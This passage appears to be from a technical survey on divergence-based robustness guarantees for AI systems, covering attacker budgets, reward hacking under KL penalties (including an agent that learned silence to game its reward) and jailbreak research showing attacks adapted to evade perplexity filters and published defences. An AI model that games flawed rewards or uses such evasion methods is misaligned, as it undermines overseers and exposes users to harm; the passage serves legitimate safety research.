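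With a total budget, the worst continuation depends on how much the attacker has already used, and the state does not record this. The designer can add the remaining budget to the state, which makes the problem larger, or fix the temperature λ. By the chain rule, a penalty on the total divergence splits into a charge at each turn. For a conversation of fixed length without discounting, and a defender that does not randomise, working backwards from the last turn gives

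W(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − λ ln E_p[exp(−W(s′)/λ)] }

The designer then searches for the λ that gives the best guarantee at the required radius.

The two kinds of budget also differ in time consistency, meaning whether a defender who solves the problem again halfway through would keep its original plan. With a per-state budget, the defender would keep its plan because the attacker's options from any state don't depend on what happened earlier. With a total budget, solving again at the tenth turn with a new divergence ball restores whatever budget the attacker used in the first nine, so the plan may change. Keeping λ fixed avoids this inconsistency, but the radius is then no longer fixed.

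To see how much the choice affects the result, suppose a conversation has 20 turns and each turn independently has a 1% chance of a harmful event under the baseline.

| Limit on the attacker | Largest chance of at least one harmful event |
|---|---|
| None of the turns may deviate | 18% |
| 0.05 nats in total | 31% |
| 0.05 nats at every turn | 68% |
| 1 nat in total | 83% |

If evidence supports a limit of 0.05 nats for a whole conversation, allowing 0.05 nats at every turn is far too pessimistic. But over 20 turns, a limit of 0.05 nats per turn is stricter than a total limit of 1 nat, because a total limit lets the attacker deviate heavily at the turns where it does the most damage and stop once the harm has happened. A total limit is appropriate when the attacker is avoiding detection over a whole conversation, and per-turn limits are appropriate when every message has to pass a filter.

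Wang and colleagues prove that once the per-state budget δ reaches ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability, the defender has to plan for the worst possible path, however unlikely it is. If p_min is one in a million, this happens at 13.8 nats per step. Well below that threshold, learning a robust policy can already take many more samples than the ordinary problem. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, their lower bound is about 10,000 times as many, ignoring constants and logarithms.

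Over an unlimited horizon, even a tiny budget per step can change how a system behaves. Suppose a machine is either working or broken, and at each step it has a 1% chance of switching to the other condition. Removing one of these transitions takes only about 0.01 nats per step, so a ball with a slightly larger radius contains a machine that never recovers and another that stays forever in whichever condition it starts in. The second machine's long-run average reward depends on its starting condition, which invalidates the standard equations for average reward. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Si, 2025) identifies this problem for rectangular sets, and its guarantees require a sufficiently small radius.

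### The ADV-0 certificate

Some guarantees for long interactions come from measuring the defender against one trained attacker and adding an allowance for the difference between that attacker and the real world, rather than from solving for the worst case. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) gives such a guarantee for ADV-0, a method for training self-driving policies.

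The driving policy is the defender and the surrounding traffic is the attacker. The baseline is a traffic generator trained on recorded driving. The attacker starts as a copy of that generator and is trained to generate traffic that lowers the driving policy's total reward, with a penalty for diverging from the baseline. The attacker's optimal response is the exponential tilt of the baseline. Training alternates between the attacker and the driving policy.

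The certificate concerns safety costs such as collisions. If the policy's expected total cost against the trained attacker is at most d, its expected cost in real traffic is at most

d + [√2 · γ · C_max / (1 − γ)²] · √KL

Here C_max is the maximum cost of a single step, and KL is the attacker's average divergence from the baseline generator. The proof compares the two kinds of traffic step by step. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation between them at one step to √(KL/2). A difference at that step can affect all later costs, which add up to at most C_max/(1 − γ). A new difference can arise at every step, which contributes a further factor of γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying these three terms together, along with a factor of 2 from the proof, gives the formula.

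With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a divergence of 0.01 nats, the allowance is about 1,400 times C_max. But even a policy that incurs the maximum cost at every step has a total discounted cost of only 100 times C_max, so the certificate is vacuous. It becomes informative only if the divergence is below about 0.00005 nats.

The proof's allowance is larger than necessary. Costs are never negative, so the factor of 2 is unnecessary, and dropping it halves the allowance to 700 times C_max. The proof also counts the generator's full divergence at every step, although ADV-0 draws the other vehicles' whole trajectory from the generator only once per scenario. Counting the divergence once reduces the allowance much further, to √(0.01/2) × 100 × C_max, or about 7 times C_max.

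A tighter formula would not widen what the certificate covers. The proof assumes that real traffic follows the baseline generator, so it uses a result about adversarial traffic to bound the loss on normal traffic. The paper also applies the bound to rare real-world events elsewhere in the ball, which would require another term for their distance from the baseline. If the trained attacker were the worst in the ball, no allowance would be necessary, because no other traffic in the ball could cause a loss greater than d. But nobody can confirm that training has found the worst attacker.

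### Getting a useful number

The simplest remedy is to shorten the horizon. The next table applies the ADV-0 formula with the same divergence of 0.01 nats, with costs in multiples of C_max.

| γ | Effective horizon, steps | Allowance in the certificate | Highest possible cost | Divergence at which the two are equal, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 0.006 |
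| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400 | 100 | 0.00005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 141,000 | 1,000 | 0.0000005 |

A lower γ is a real improvement only if the task is short or the system regularly starts afresh, as an assistant does when answering unrelated questions. Otherwise the designer gets a better-looking bound by ignoring later harm.

A designer can also keep a budget for each turn but calculate the worst case exactly. Suppose every step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mishap that does 1 unit of harm and has no effect on later steps. With γ = 0.99, the expected total harm is 0.1. An attacker with 0.01 nats at every step can raise the chance of a mishap to about 0.8%, which raises the total to 0.82. The general formula allows an increase of 1,400 for the same divergence, because it also covers cases in which one bad step ruins everything after it. A designer who knows how much a bad step affects later ones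 can calculate a much tighter bound.

For language models, the designer can also measure divergence on the outcomes that matter instead of on the exact words. If fine-tuning raises the share of harmful answers from 1% to 5%, the divergence between the distributions over harmful and harmless answers is 0.041 nats, even if the divergence between the distributions over full texts is 60 nats. Bounding the smaller divergence can meaningfully limit how often harm happens, though not how bad each instance is.

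Direct measurement avoids the formulas. The ADV-0 experiments tested driving policies in simulated scenarios that start from real driving records. The next table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a crash, averaged over six learning algorithms. CAT is an earlier method whose attacker tries only to cause collisions.

| Training | Replayed traffic | ADV-0 attacks | Average of five kinds of traffic |
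|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed traffic only | 20.9 | 37.4 | 32.0 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| ADV-0, attacker does not learn | 16.7 | 31.7 | 25.8 |
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 24.0 |

The policies trained with ADV-0 also did better in risky scenes selected from real driving records. When the other vehicles reacted to the car, the shortest time to a collision averaged 0.99 seconds for these policies, compared with 0.59 seconds for policies trained only on replayed traffic. These results are far more informative than the certificate, but a crash rate of 24% shows that the problem is not solved.

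Measurements, however, apply only to the attackers tested. ADV-0 chooses its attacks using a quick estimate of how much reward the driving policy will lose. In a separate check, those attacks left the policy with an average return of 29.9, while full simulation of the same candidates found attacks that left it with 27.6. The number of runs matters too. If a defender survives 300 independent attempts by one attacker, the designer can be 95% confident that this attacker succeeds less than about 1% of the time, but it could still succeed if it can try thousands of times.

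## Serious harm at a small divergence

An attacker who can try thousands of times needs only one bad answer, which may require little divergence from the baseline. KL divergence depends on how unlikely a change is under the baseline, not on what the change does.

### Rarity and harm

Suppose a medical assistant opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and in 1% it misplaces a decimal point and recommends ten times the correct dose. One modified version opens half of its answers with "Certainly". Another gets the dose wrong half the time. Both are equally far from the original:

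0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.61 nats

A harmless change can require a larger divergence than a deadly one. Making the overdose certain requires a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, while always opening with a greeting that the original policy uses once in a million answers requires 13.8 nats.

The robust value depends on consequences, because the worst attacker picks the deviation with the lowest value. But it is only as accurate as the designer's table of values and estimate of how often the baseline causes harm. A small measured divergence between two models is not evidence that they are about equally safe.

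### Keeping the worst of many answers

An attacker can move away from the baseline without changing the model, by asking the same question n times and keeping the answer it likes best. Developers use the same procedure, called best-of-n sampling, to pick the answer with the highest reward.

To find its divergence, rank all possible answers by how much the attacker wants them, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 to 1. Under the baseline, u is uniform. The best of n answers has density n·u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of that density is

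ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 10,000 tries this is 8.2 nats, and those tries find a one-in-10,000 answer 63% of the time.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. It is nearly exact when every answer is very unlikely and no two answers have the same score. With two equally likely answers, however, the divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit.

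The difference matters for an attacker who cares only whether an answer is harmful. This attacker keeps a harmful answer if it finds one and otherwise keeps a random one. The table shows the attacker's true divergence when one in 10,000 baseline answers is harmful.

| Tries | Chance of a harmful answer | Formula, nats | True divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.9 | 0.56 |
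| 10,000 | 63% | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10.5 | 9.2 |

Making a thousand tries adds only about half a nat of divergence, because usually all of them fail and the attacker keeps an ordinary answer. For a one-in-a-million harm, a radius of 0.3 nats allows about 32,000 tries.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) gives a different conversion, proving that, for long texts, best-of-N behaves much like the best policy within a KL radius of ln N. By that rule, 0.3 nats would correspond to fewer than two tries. But the proof assumes that the model draws every token independently and that the reward adds up over tokens, and these assumptions poorly describe a rare harm that either happens or does not.

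A density-ratio cap fits this attacker better than a KL ball. Best-of-n sampling never makes an answer more than n times as likely, so a cap of n covers anyone who gets n tries, whatever they are looking for. With a cap of 10,000, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm can rise to at most 1%. With a KL ball of 8.2 nats, which is large enough to include every best-of-10,000 attacker, it can rise to about 64%.

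The cap does not cover an attacker who learns from failed attempts and rewrites the question. It is also hard to check, because it applies to every possible answer, including those too rare to appear in any sample. A designer can more easily impose a cap on the defender's own model. Quantilization, for example, samples from the top 1/c of baseline answers, ranked by reward, so no harm becomes more than c times as likely as under the baseline. The drawback is that the same limit applies to excellent answers.

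### Forecasting the baseline rate of harm

These figures depend on a baseline rate that an ordinary test is too small to measure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore extrapolate from small tests. They estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is often above zero even when no sampled answer was harmful. They then fit a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number of queries, using the ten highest values of p in the test.

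Their main experiment simulated attempts to get instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. To avoid sampling millions of answers, they computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence for each query. They then used the probabilities from 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was about fiftyfold (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

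Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer across many queries could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one. A developer who looks only for a reliable jailbreak would miss this risk.

If the true baseline rate is one in 20,000 instead of the estimated one in a million, the highest rate that an attacker limited to 0.3 nats of divergence can reach rises only from 3.2% to 5.0%. Under a density-ratio cap, the same fiftyfold error raises the attacker's limit fiftyfold.

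The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues point out that real adversaries may adapt. Their method therefore helps estimate the centre of the ball, but not how far an attacker will move from it. They also evaluated it only on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

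The baseline may itself be an imperfect copy. Language models learn to imitate human text, and developers then often train them to earn reward while penalising their divergence from the imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this penalty would not reliably restrain a very capable agent. They assume that the reward is flawed, so that a policy earning close to the maximum is likely to be dangerous. Their argument then has four premises:

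1. A Bayesian imitator, which weighs many explanations of its data, cannot be certain how people would act in a new situation. It gives some probability to actions that those people would never take.
2. An agent trained for reward can make those actions much more likely at a moderate divergence from the imitator.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, even if carrying them out takes great skill.
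4. A good imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour, because it considers simple explanations more probable.

If all four hold, a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward is close to the imitator even though no human would follow it. A small divergence from the imitator does not imply a small divergence from the people it imitates. For example, if the imitator sometimes takes an action that people never take, an agent identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

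Cohen and colleagues prove a version of the argument using Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that weights every computable explanation, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. Each explanation of human behaviour has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. The data so far provide no evidence against the counterpart, because both explanations have made the same predictions.

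If describing the event and the switch takes Δ extra bits, the imitator assigns at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability to explanations that include the switch. An agent can then follow the switched policy while diverging from the imitator by at most Δ ln 2 nats. The published theorem has a somewhat larger constant. With 30 extra bits, the bound is about 21 nats over the agent's whole remaining lifetime, however long that is.

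More training data barely helps, because the agent only has to wait for a more complicated event. The complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Total variation would be a worse limit, according to the paper's analysis. An agent limited by total variation makes an action more likely only if the action is optimal for the flawed reward. This is true even if the baseline perfectly copies a trusted person, because total variation adds no extra penalty for actions that are rare under the baseline.

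### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by training an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. The language model Mixtral-8x7B served as the imitator and wrote the student's lines. The teacher's reward was a separate model's rating of how positive each of the student's replies sounded. Each transcript was 256 tokens long, and the agent's design limited its total divergence to 10 or 20 nats.

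The agents learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tended to get a silent student, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agents used most of their divergence early to establish the silence, and continuing it took little more. With 20 nats of divergence, they also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the transcript.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, compared the teachers in pairs.

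| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat agent | Original, 85% | Original, 71% |
| Original model against 20-nat agent | Original, 89% | Original, 96% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82% | 10-nat, 86% |

An agent within 10 nats of the imitator can do, in every conversation, anything that the imitator does in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers with silence in even one in 22,000 human conversations. If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training text, even though it is within 10 nats of the imitator.

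The experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple, inhuman behaviour while diverging little from the baseline policy. It does not test the third premise, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning the maximum reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as bad rather than catastrophic. They also acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and that both the imitator and the agent were too weak to test the theory directly. They discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

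### The "mightn't do" alternative

The proposed remedy changes the baseline to replace the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of human behaviour assigns to it, rather than an average across those explanations. If even one plausible explanation gives an action zero probability, the agent cannot take it.

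Suppose a teacher replies with probability 0.99, 0.90 or 0.70, depending on which of three plausible explanations is correct, and otherwise stays silent. The lowest probabilities are 0.70 for replying and 0.01 for silence. They add up to 0.71, and with the remaining probability of 0.29 the imitator asks a human for help.

If the true description of the human is among the plausible explanations, the new baseline never gives an action more probability than the human does. Any policy is therefore at least as far from this baseline as from the human, so limiting its divergence from the baseline also limits its divergence from the human. The guarantee holds with high probability if the designer sets the threshold for plausibility low enough.

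The drawback is that the agent must sometimes stop and ask. An earlier theorem shows that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so it asks less and less often. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator, or even a faithful approximation, for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a start, but hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible. Keeping an agent from radically inhuman behaviour could also limit how far it surpasses humans.

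### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

Cohen and colleagues show how a flawed baseline weakens a KL limit. The limit can also fail with a perfect baseline if the reward has certain kinds of error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward an agent maximises as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

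A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. If the reward U is heavy-tailed under the baseline and has a finite mean, then for any reward level and any positive divergence limit, some policy provably earns an average reward above that level while staying below that limit. The result applies to language models if the reward depends only on the finished text.

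The policy in the proof makes rewards above a high threshold t occur with probability c/t, as in the earlier example of unbounded losses. This raises the average reward by at least about c. The table gives the policy's divergence from the baseline when c is 10, first when rewards under the baseline exceed x with probability 1/x³ and then when that probability is e^(−x). The last column uses chi-squared divergence instead of KL.

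| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL, tail 1/x³ | KL, tail e^(−x) | Chi-squared, tail 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 | 100 million |
| 1 billion | 0.000001% | 0.0000004 | 10 | 100 billion |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence goes to zero while the gain in reward stays the same. If the true value V is light-tailed, its average can barely change at such small divergences. Nearly all of the extra reward is then error, and the agent is no more useful than the baseline. This holds even if the error depends on the true value.

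The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if X and V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution. Independence is essential to this result. In one of their examples, the error is zero on average but only mediocre answers have noisy scores, so selecting for very high scores selects mediocre answers.

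They tested two real reward models for heavy tails, one based on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were close to a normal distribution, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring texts also found nothing alarming. Using the best one in 1% of answers would produce a divergence of 13.4 nats from the baseline and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

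This is decent evidence about two fairly small reward models. The search covered a tiny part of the space of texts, and Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the reward, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) later created the problem deliberately by training with a KL penalty on an artificially heavy-tailed reward. The true reward first improved and then collapsed. Penalties from the Rényi family that weight large probability ratios more heavily gave steadier results.

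Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose clipped reward penalizes a huge loss no more than a moderate one.

### Chi-squared penalties

The last column of the table shows that the policy in that proof has an extremely large chi-squared divergence from the baseline. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) recommends chi-squared divergence for training on a fixed set of human preferences. In that paper's setting, the reward is bounded, and it is wrong because the data contain few examples of some answers.

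If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty has strength κ, the best policy can make an answer up to about exp(1/κ) times as likely as the reference model does. If the penalty is instead the sum of chi-squared and KL, the limit is roughly 1 + 1/κ. At κ = 0.1, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11.

In one of their examples of this effect, the reference model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives two rare answers 0.5% of the time each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Its remaining answers are also worth 0. The data happen to contain neither rare answer, and the learned reward scores the worthless one as if it were the good one.

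| Policy | Safe answer | Worthless rare answer | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, κ = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, κ = 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.42 |
| Chi-squared and KL, κ = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

A stronger KL penalty fixes much of the problem here. But Huang and colleagues show that as the dataset grows and the rare answers become rarer, the policy's value approaches that of the safe answer exponentially more slowly under even the best KL penalty than under the mixed penalty. Their method, χPO, needs only a one-line change to a standard form of preference optimisation. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also derives tighter performance bounds for a mixture of chi-squared and KL than for KL alone.

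The mixed penalty limits good answers as much as bad ones. If the reference model produces an excellent solution once in 10,000 attempts, the mixed penalty at κ = 0.1 lets training raise that rate to only about once in 1,000, while a KL penalty of the same strength could make the solution common. The designer also has to choose κ, and its best value depends on quantities that Huang and colleagues do not know how to estimate from the data.

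Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar penalty from a different assumption. They suppose that the reward the agent sees has a correlation r with the true reward under the baseline. Measure both rewards in standard deviations, and split the visible reward into a part proportional to the true one and an unrelated remainder. A policy at chi-squared divergence χ² can move the average of that remainder by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². Therefore

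true gain ≥ [visible gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a visible gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a visible gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

Laidlaw and colleagues measure this divergence over the situations each policy reaches and the actions it takes over time, because a small difference in actions can lead to very different situations. They cannot calculate it directly, so they estimate it with a discriminator network, as RIGID does. In simulated traffic, pandemic control, blood-glucose control and language-model training, this approach achieved higher true reward than penalising differences in actions alone. Chi-squared was usually less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty. The guarantee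 still requires the designer to know r, which depends on a true reward that has not been specified.

### The same ball around an attacker

Cohen and colleagues and Kwa and colleagues both study a designer trying to restrain an agent that does harm because it pursues a flawed reward. An attacker who wants harm needs no such flaw, so it does not matter whether reward-maximising policies are simple or whether the reward's errors have heavy tails. The worst case depends on the harm's baseline probability and its size. Damage is limited if every outcome is worth between 0 and 1, but the worst case over a KL ball is infinite if losses have a heavy tail and no upper limit, as shown earlier.

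Training an agent with a chi-squared penalty restrains the agent, but drawing a chi-squared ball around an attacker only assumes that the attacker is weaker. The resulting guarantee looks better, but the assumption needs its own justification. For example, a limit on the attacker's tries could support a density-ratio cap.

Defending against attackers also calls for the opposite kind of baseline from restraining an agent. The pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues gives every action too little probability, so a ball around it is too small, which suits a designer restraining an agent. A defender who wants to cover all plausible attackers should instead err toward a larger ball, which an ordinary Bayesian average provides. If the average gives weight w to the true baseline, every attacker's divergence from the average is at most ln(1/w) more than its divergence from the true baseline.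 With ten equally weighted candidates, one of them correct, adding 2.3 nats to the radius covers every attacker in the original ball.

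## Attackers outside the ball

Every guarantee so far assumes that the attacker is inside the ball. A correct bound may offer no protection against an attacker outside it.

Suppose every prompt an attacker writes uses a trick that appears in one in a million ordinary prompts. The attacker's KL divergence from the baseline is then at least 13.8 nats, far outside a ball of radius 0.3 nats. If ordinary users never write such prompts, no finite radius is large enough to include the attacker.

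Some successful attacks are extremely improbable. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) estimates how likely each token is to follow the one before it, using counts of neighbouring pairs in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. Its filter rejects a prompt if any run of eight tokens has a perplexity above 38,276, a limit that lets 99.9% of ordinary prompts through. A run at that limit has a probability of about 10⁻³² given its first token. The two most effective attacks in the study search for token strings without regard to fluency, and the filter reduced their success to almost zero.

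### Attacks that use likely text

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for strings that pass it. Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to do this and tried them on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack, in percent.

| Model | No filter | Adapted to pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 95 | 80 |
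| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 96 |
| Gemma 7B | 46 | 45 |
| Vicuna 13B | 98 | 95 |
| Average of all ten | 89 | 82 |

The three attacks designed to produce readable text lost little or no effectiveness under the filter, but they averaged only 10% to 19%. Having to pass the filter therefore weakened the strongest attacker only slightly. The limit is loose, though, and a prompt can pass a test on pairs of tokens without resembling anything a person would write.

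Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, looked for attacks that are likely in a stricter sense. They trained an attacker to continue harmless Reddit conversations in ways that lead a target model to produce unsafe text, and also rewarded it for continuations that the target itself would probably have written. The table gives results against Llama-3.1 8B. Surprise is the average −ln(probability) per token under the target model.

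| Source of the attacker's text | Surprise per token, nats | Unsafe replies, % |
|---|---|---|
| The target model itself | 3.07 | 2.6 |
| Model fine-tuned on prompts that elicit toxic text | 3.53 | 7.4 |
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0 |
| Prompts written by people to elicit unsafe text | 4.28 | 3.0 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier trained attacker | 4.42 | 5.7 |

ASTPrompter elicited over five times as many unsafe replies as the best alternative, with text only slightly less likely than the target's own. An attacker trained against Mistral 7B also worked on models it wasn't trained against, with an average probability of an unsafe reply between 66% and 71% on Llama, Qwen and TinyLlama. However, these were base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant, so the results provide little evidence about how often likely text elicits unsafe replies from a model trained to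 refuse.

Likely text can still be far from the baseline, because surprise and divergence are different quantities:

KL(q‖p) = average surprise of the attacker's text under p − entropy of q

The entropy of q measures how varied the attacker's text is. If ASTPrompter's text were as varied as the target's own, its divergence would be 3.67 − 3.07 = 0.60 nats per token, or 18 nats over a 30-token prompt. Less varied text would have a larger divergence. An attacker who always sends the same ordinary sentence has zero entropy, so its divergence equals the sentence's surprise. Attacks can therefore read naturally and still lie well outside a ball defined over whole texts.

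### Adaptive attackers

Most defences face weaker tests than this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and gave the attacker a lot of computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with the adapted ones. Circuit Breakers, the method behind the Llama-3-RR model that did well against FRPO, failed every time.

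The most relevant case is *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (RPO; Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024). It states a max-min problem in which the attacker may rewrite a prompt in any way that fits the model's input. The RPO algorithm searches for a string of tokens to add to every prompt, but it optimizes that string against the worst of a chosen set of known attacks. Zhou and colleagues reported that attacks on the defended models succeeded 6% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Llama 2, while Nasr and colleagues reached a 98% success rate against RPO. The figures come from different benchmarks, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. A more likely explanation is that the search covered only a few of the kinds of rewrite that the objective allowed.

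Nasr and colleagues write that robust optimisation can give meaningful robustness, but only when training keeps searching for new attacks, and only within the space of attacks it searches. A designer working with a divergence ball should likewise expect robustness only against attackers inside the ball, and only if training keeps searching the ball for new attacks.

They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded every time. A test counted as a success for the participants if any of them found an attack, so their rate reflects the best of a crowd rather than a typical attacker. The 12 defences, which did not include AdvGame or WARDEN, faced different tests, so they can't be ranked by their percentages.

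Training against an attacker that learns may help, but the attacker can end up using only a narrow set of attacks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender in alternation with GRPO, penalising each for diverging from its starting model. The attacks became less varied as training went on, and two recent remedies did not fix this. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that this may make the defender less robust to unfamiliar attacks. A defender can therefore be unprepared even for attackers inside the ball.

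### One malicious sender in 10,000

Whether an attacker is inside the ball also depends on whose behaviour the ball describes. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and every malicious request uses a trick that is rare in the baseline. The table compares the malicious sender with the total traffic.

| Share of baseline prompts that use the trick | KL, malicious sender alone | KL, total traffic | Chi-squared, total traffic | Smallest sufficient ε |
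|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| One in a trillion | 27.6 | 0.0017 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 0.022 | 10⁹² | 0.0001 |
| Zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0.0001 |

An operator could correctly report that total traffic stayed within 0.03 nats of the baseline while one sender was 230 nats away. A guarantee over that ball applies to the average over all requests, which the malicious sender hardly affects.

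A contamination ball fits this situation better, because an ε of 0.0001 is enough in every row, however rare the trick is. For the permissive answer in the lock example, the robust value is

0.9999 × 0.972 + 0.0001 × 0 = 0.9719

The designer still has to justify ε, which is the malicious share of requests, not of users. If one user in 10,000 is malicious and sends 1,000 requests while everyone else sends one, the malicious share is about 9%, just below the 10.6% at which the cautious answer starts to give the better guarantee.

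The figure of 0.9719 is no guarantee about the answer that the malicious sender receives. This may be acceptable for locks, and it is acceptable in poker, where a restricted Nash response defends against the same kind of ball and the stakes limit the loss on each hand, but it is not acceptable if one answer could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the worst answer does as much harm as a million ordinary conversations do good. The robust value is then about 0.972 − 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or −99. The contamination ball reveals this problem only if the designer has included the catastrophe in the table of values. The result then depends almost entirely on ε and the size of the worst loss, and the logs may contain no evidence about either.

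A designer may instead want to keep the probability of any catastrophe low. A million requests would include about 100 malicious ones. If the defender fails on the worst possible request once in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a failure rate of about one in 10,000 on the worst possible request. The distance between total traffic and the baseline does not help establish that rate, because the malicious requests can be anything.

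### Filters that enforce a limit

An operator can limit how far attackers diverge from a baseline by blocking improbable prompts. Since entropy is never negative, an attacker's divergence is at most the average surprise of its prompts under the baseline. If a filter blocks every prompt whose surprise exceeds c nats per token, any sender whose n-token prompts get through diverges from the filter's own distribution by at most about c × n nats.

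A perplexity limit does enforce a ball, but the ball may be huge. The limit used by Boreiko and colleagues corresponds to 10.6 nats per token, or about 200 nats for a passage of 20 tokens. A guarantee at that radius would be nearly worthless. Even under this limit, their strongest attack succeeded 82% of the time on average.

A stricter filter gives more protection. When Boreiko and colleagues set the limit so that 5% of ordinary text failed, the strongest attack reached a success rate of only about 25% on Llama 2 7B, in a test with 50 requests. But when attackers are rare, most of the prompts this filter blocks are ordinary ones. If 100 prompts in a million were malicious, it would block about 50,000 ordinary prompts, and even if it caught every attack, only one blocked prompt in 500 would be malicious. The looser limit would block about 1,000 ordinary prompts, and at best one blocked prompt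 in 11 would be malicious.

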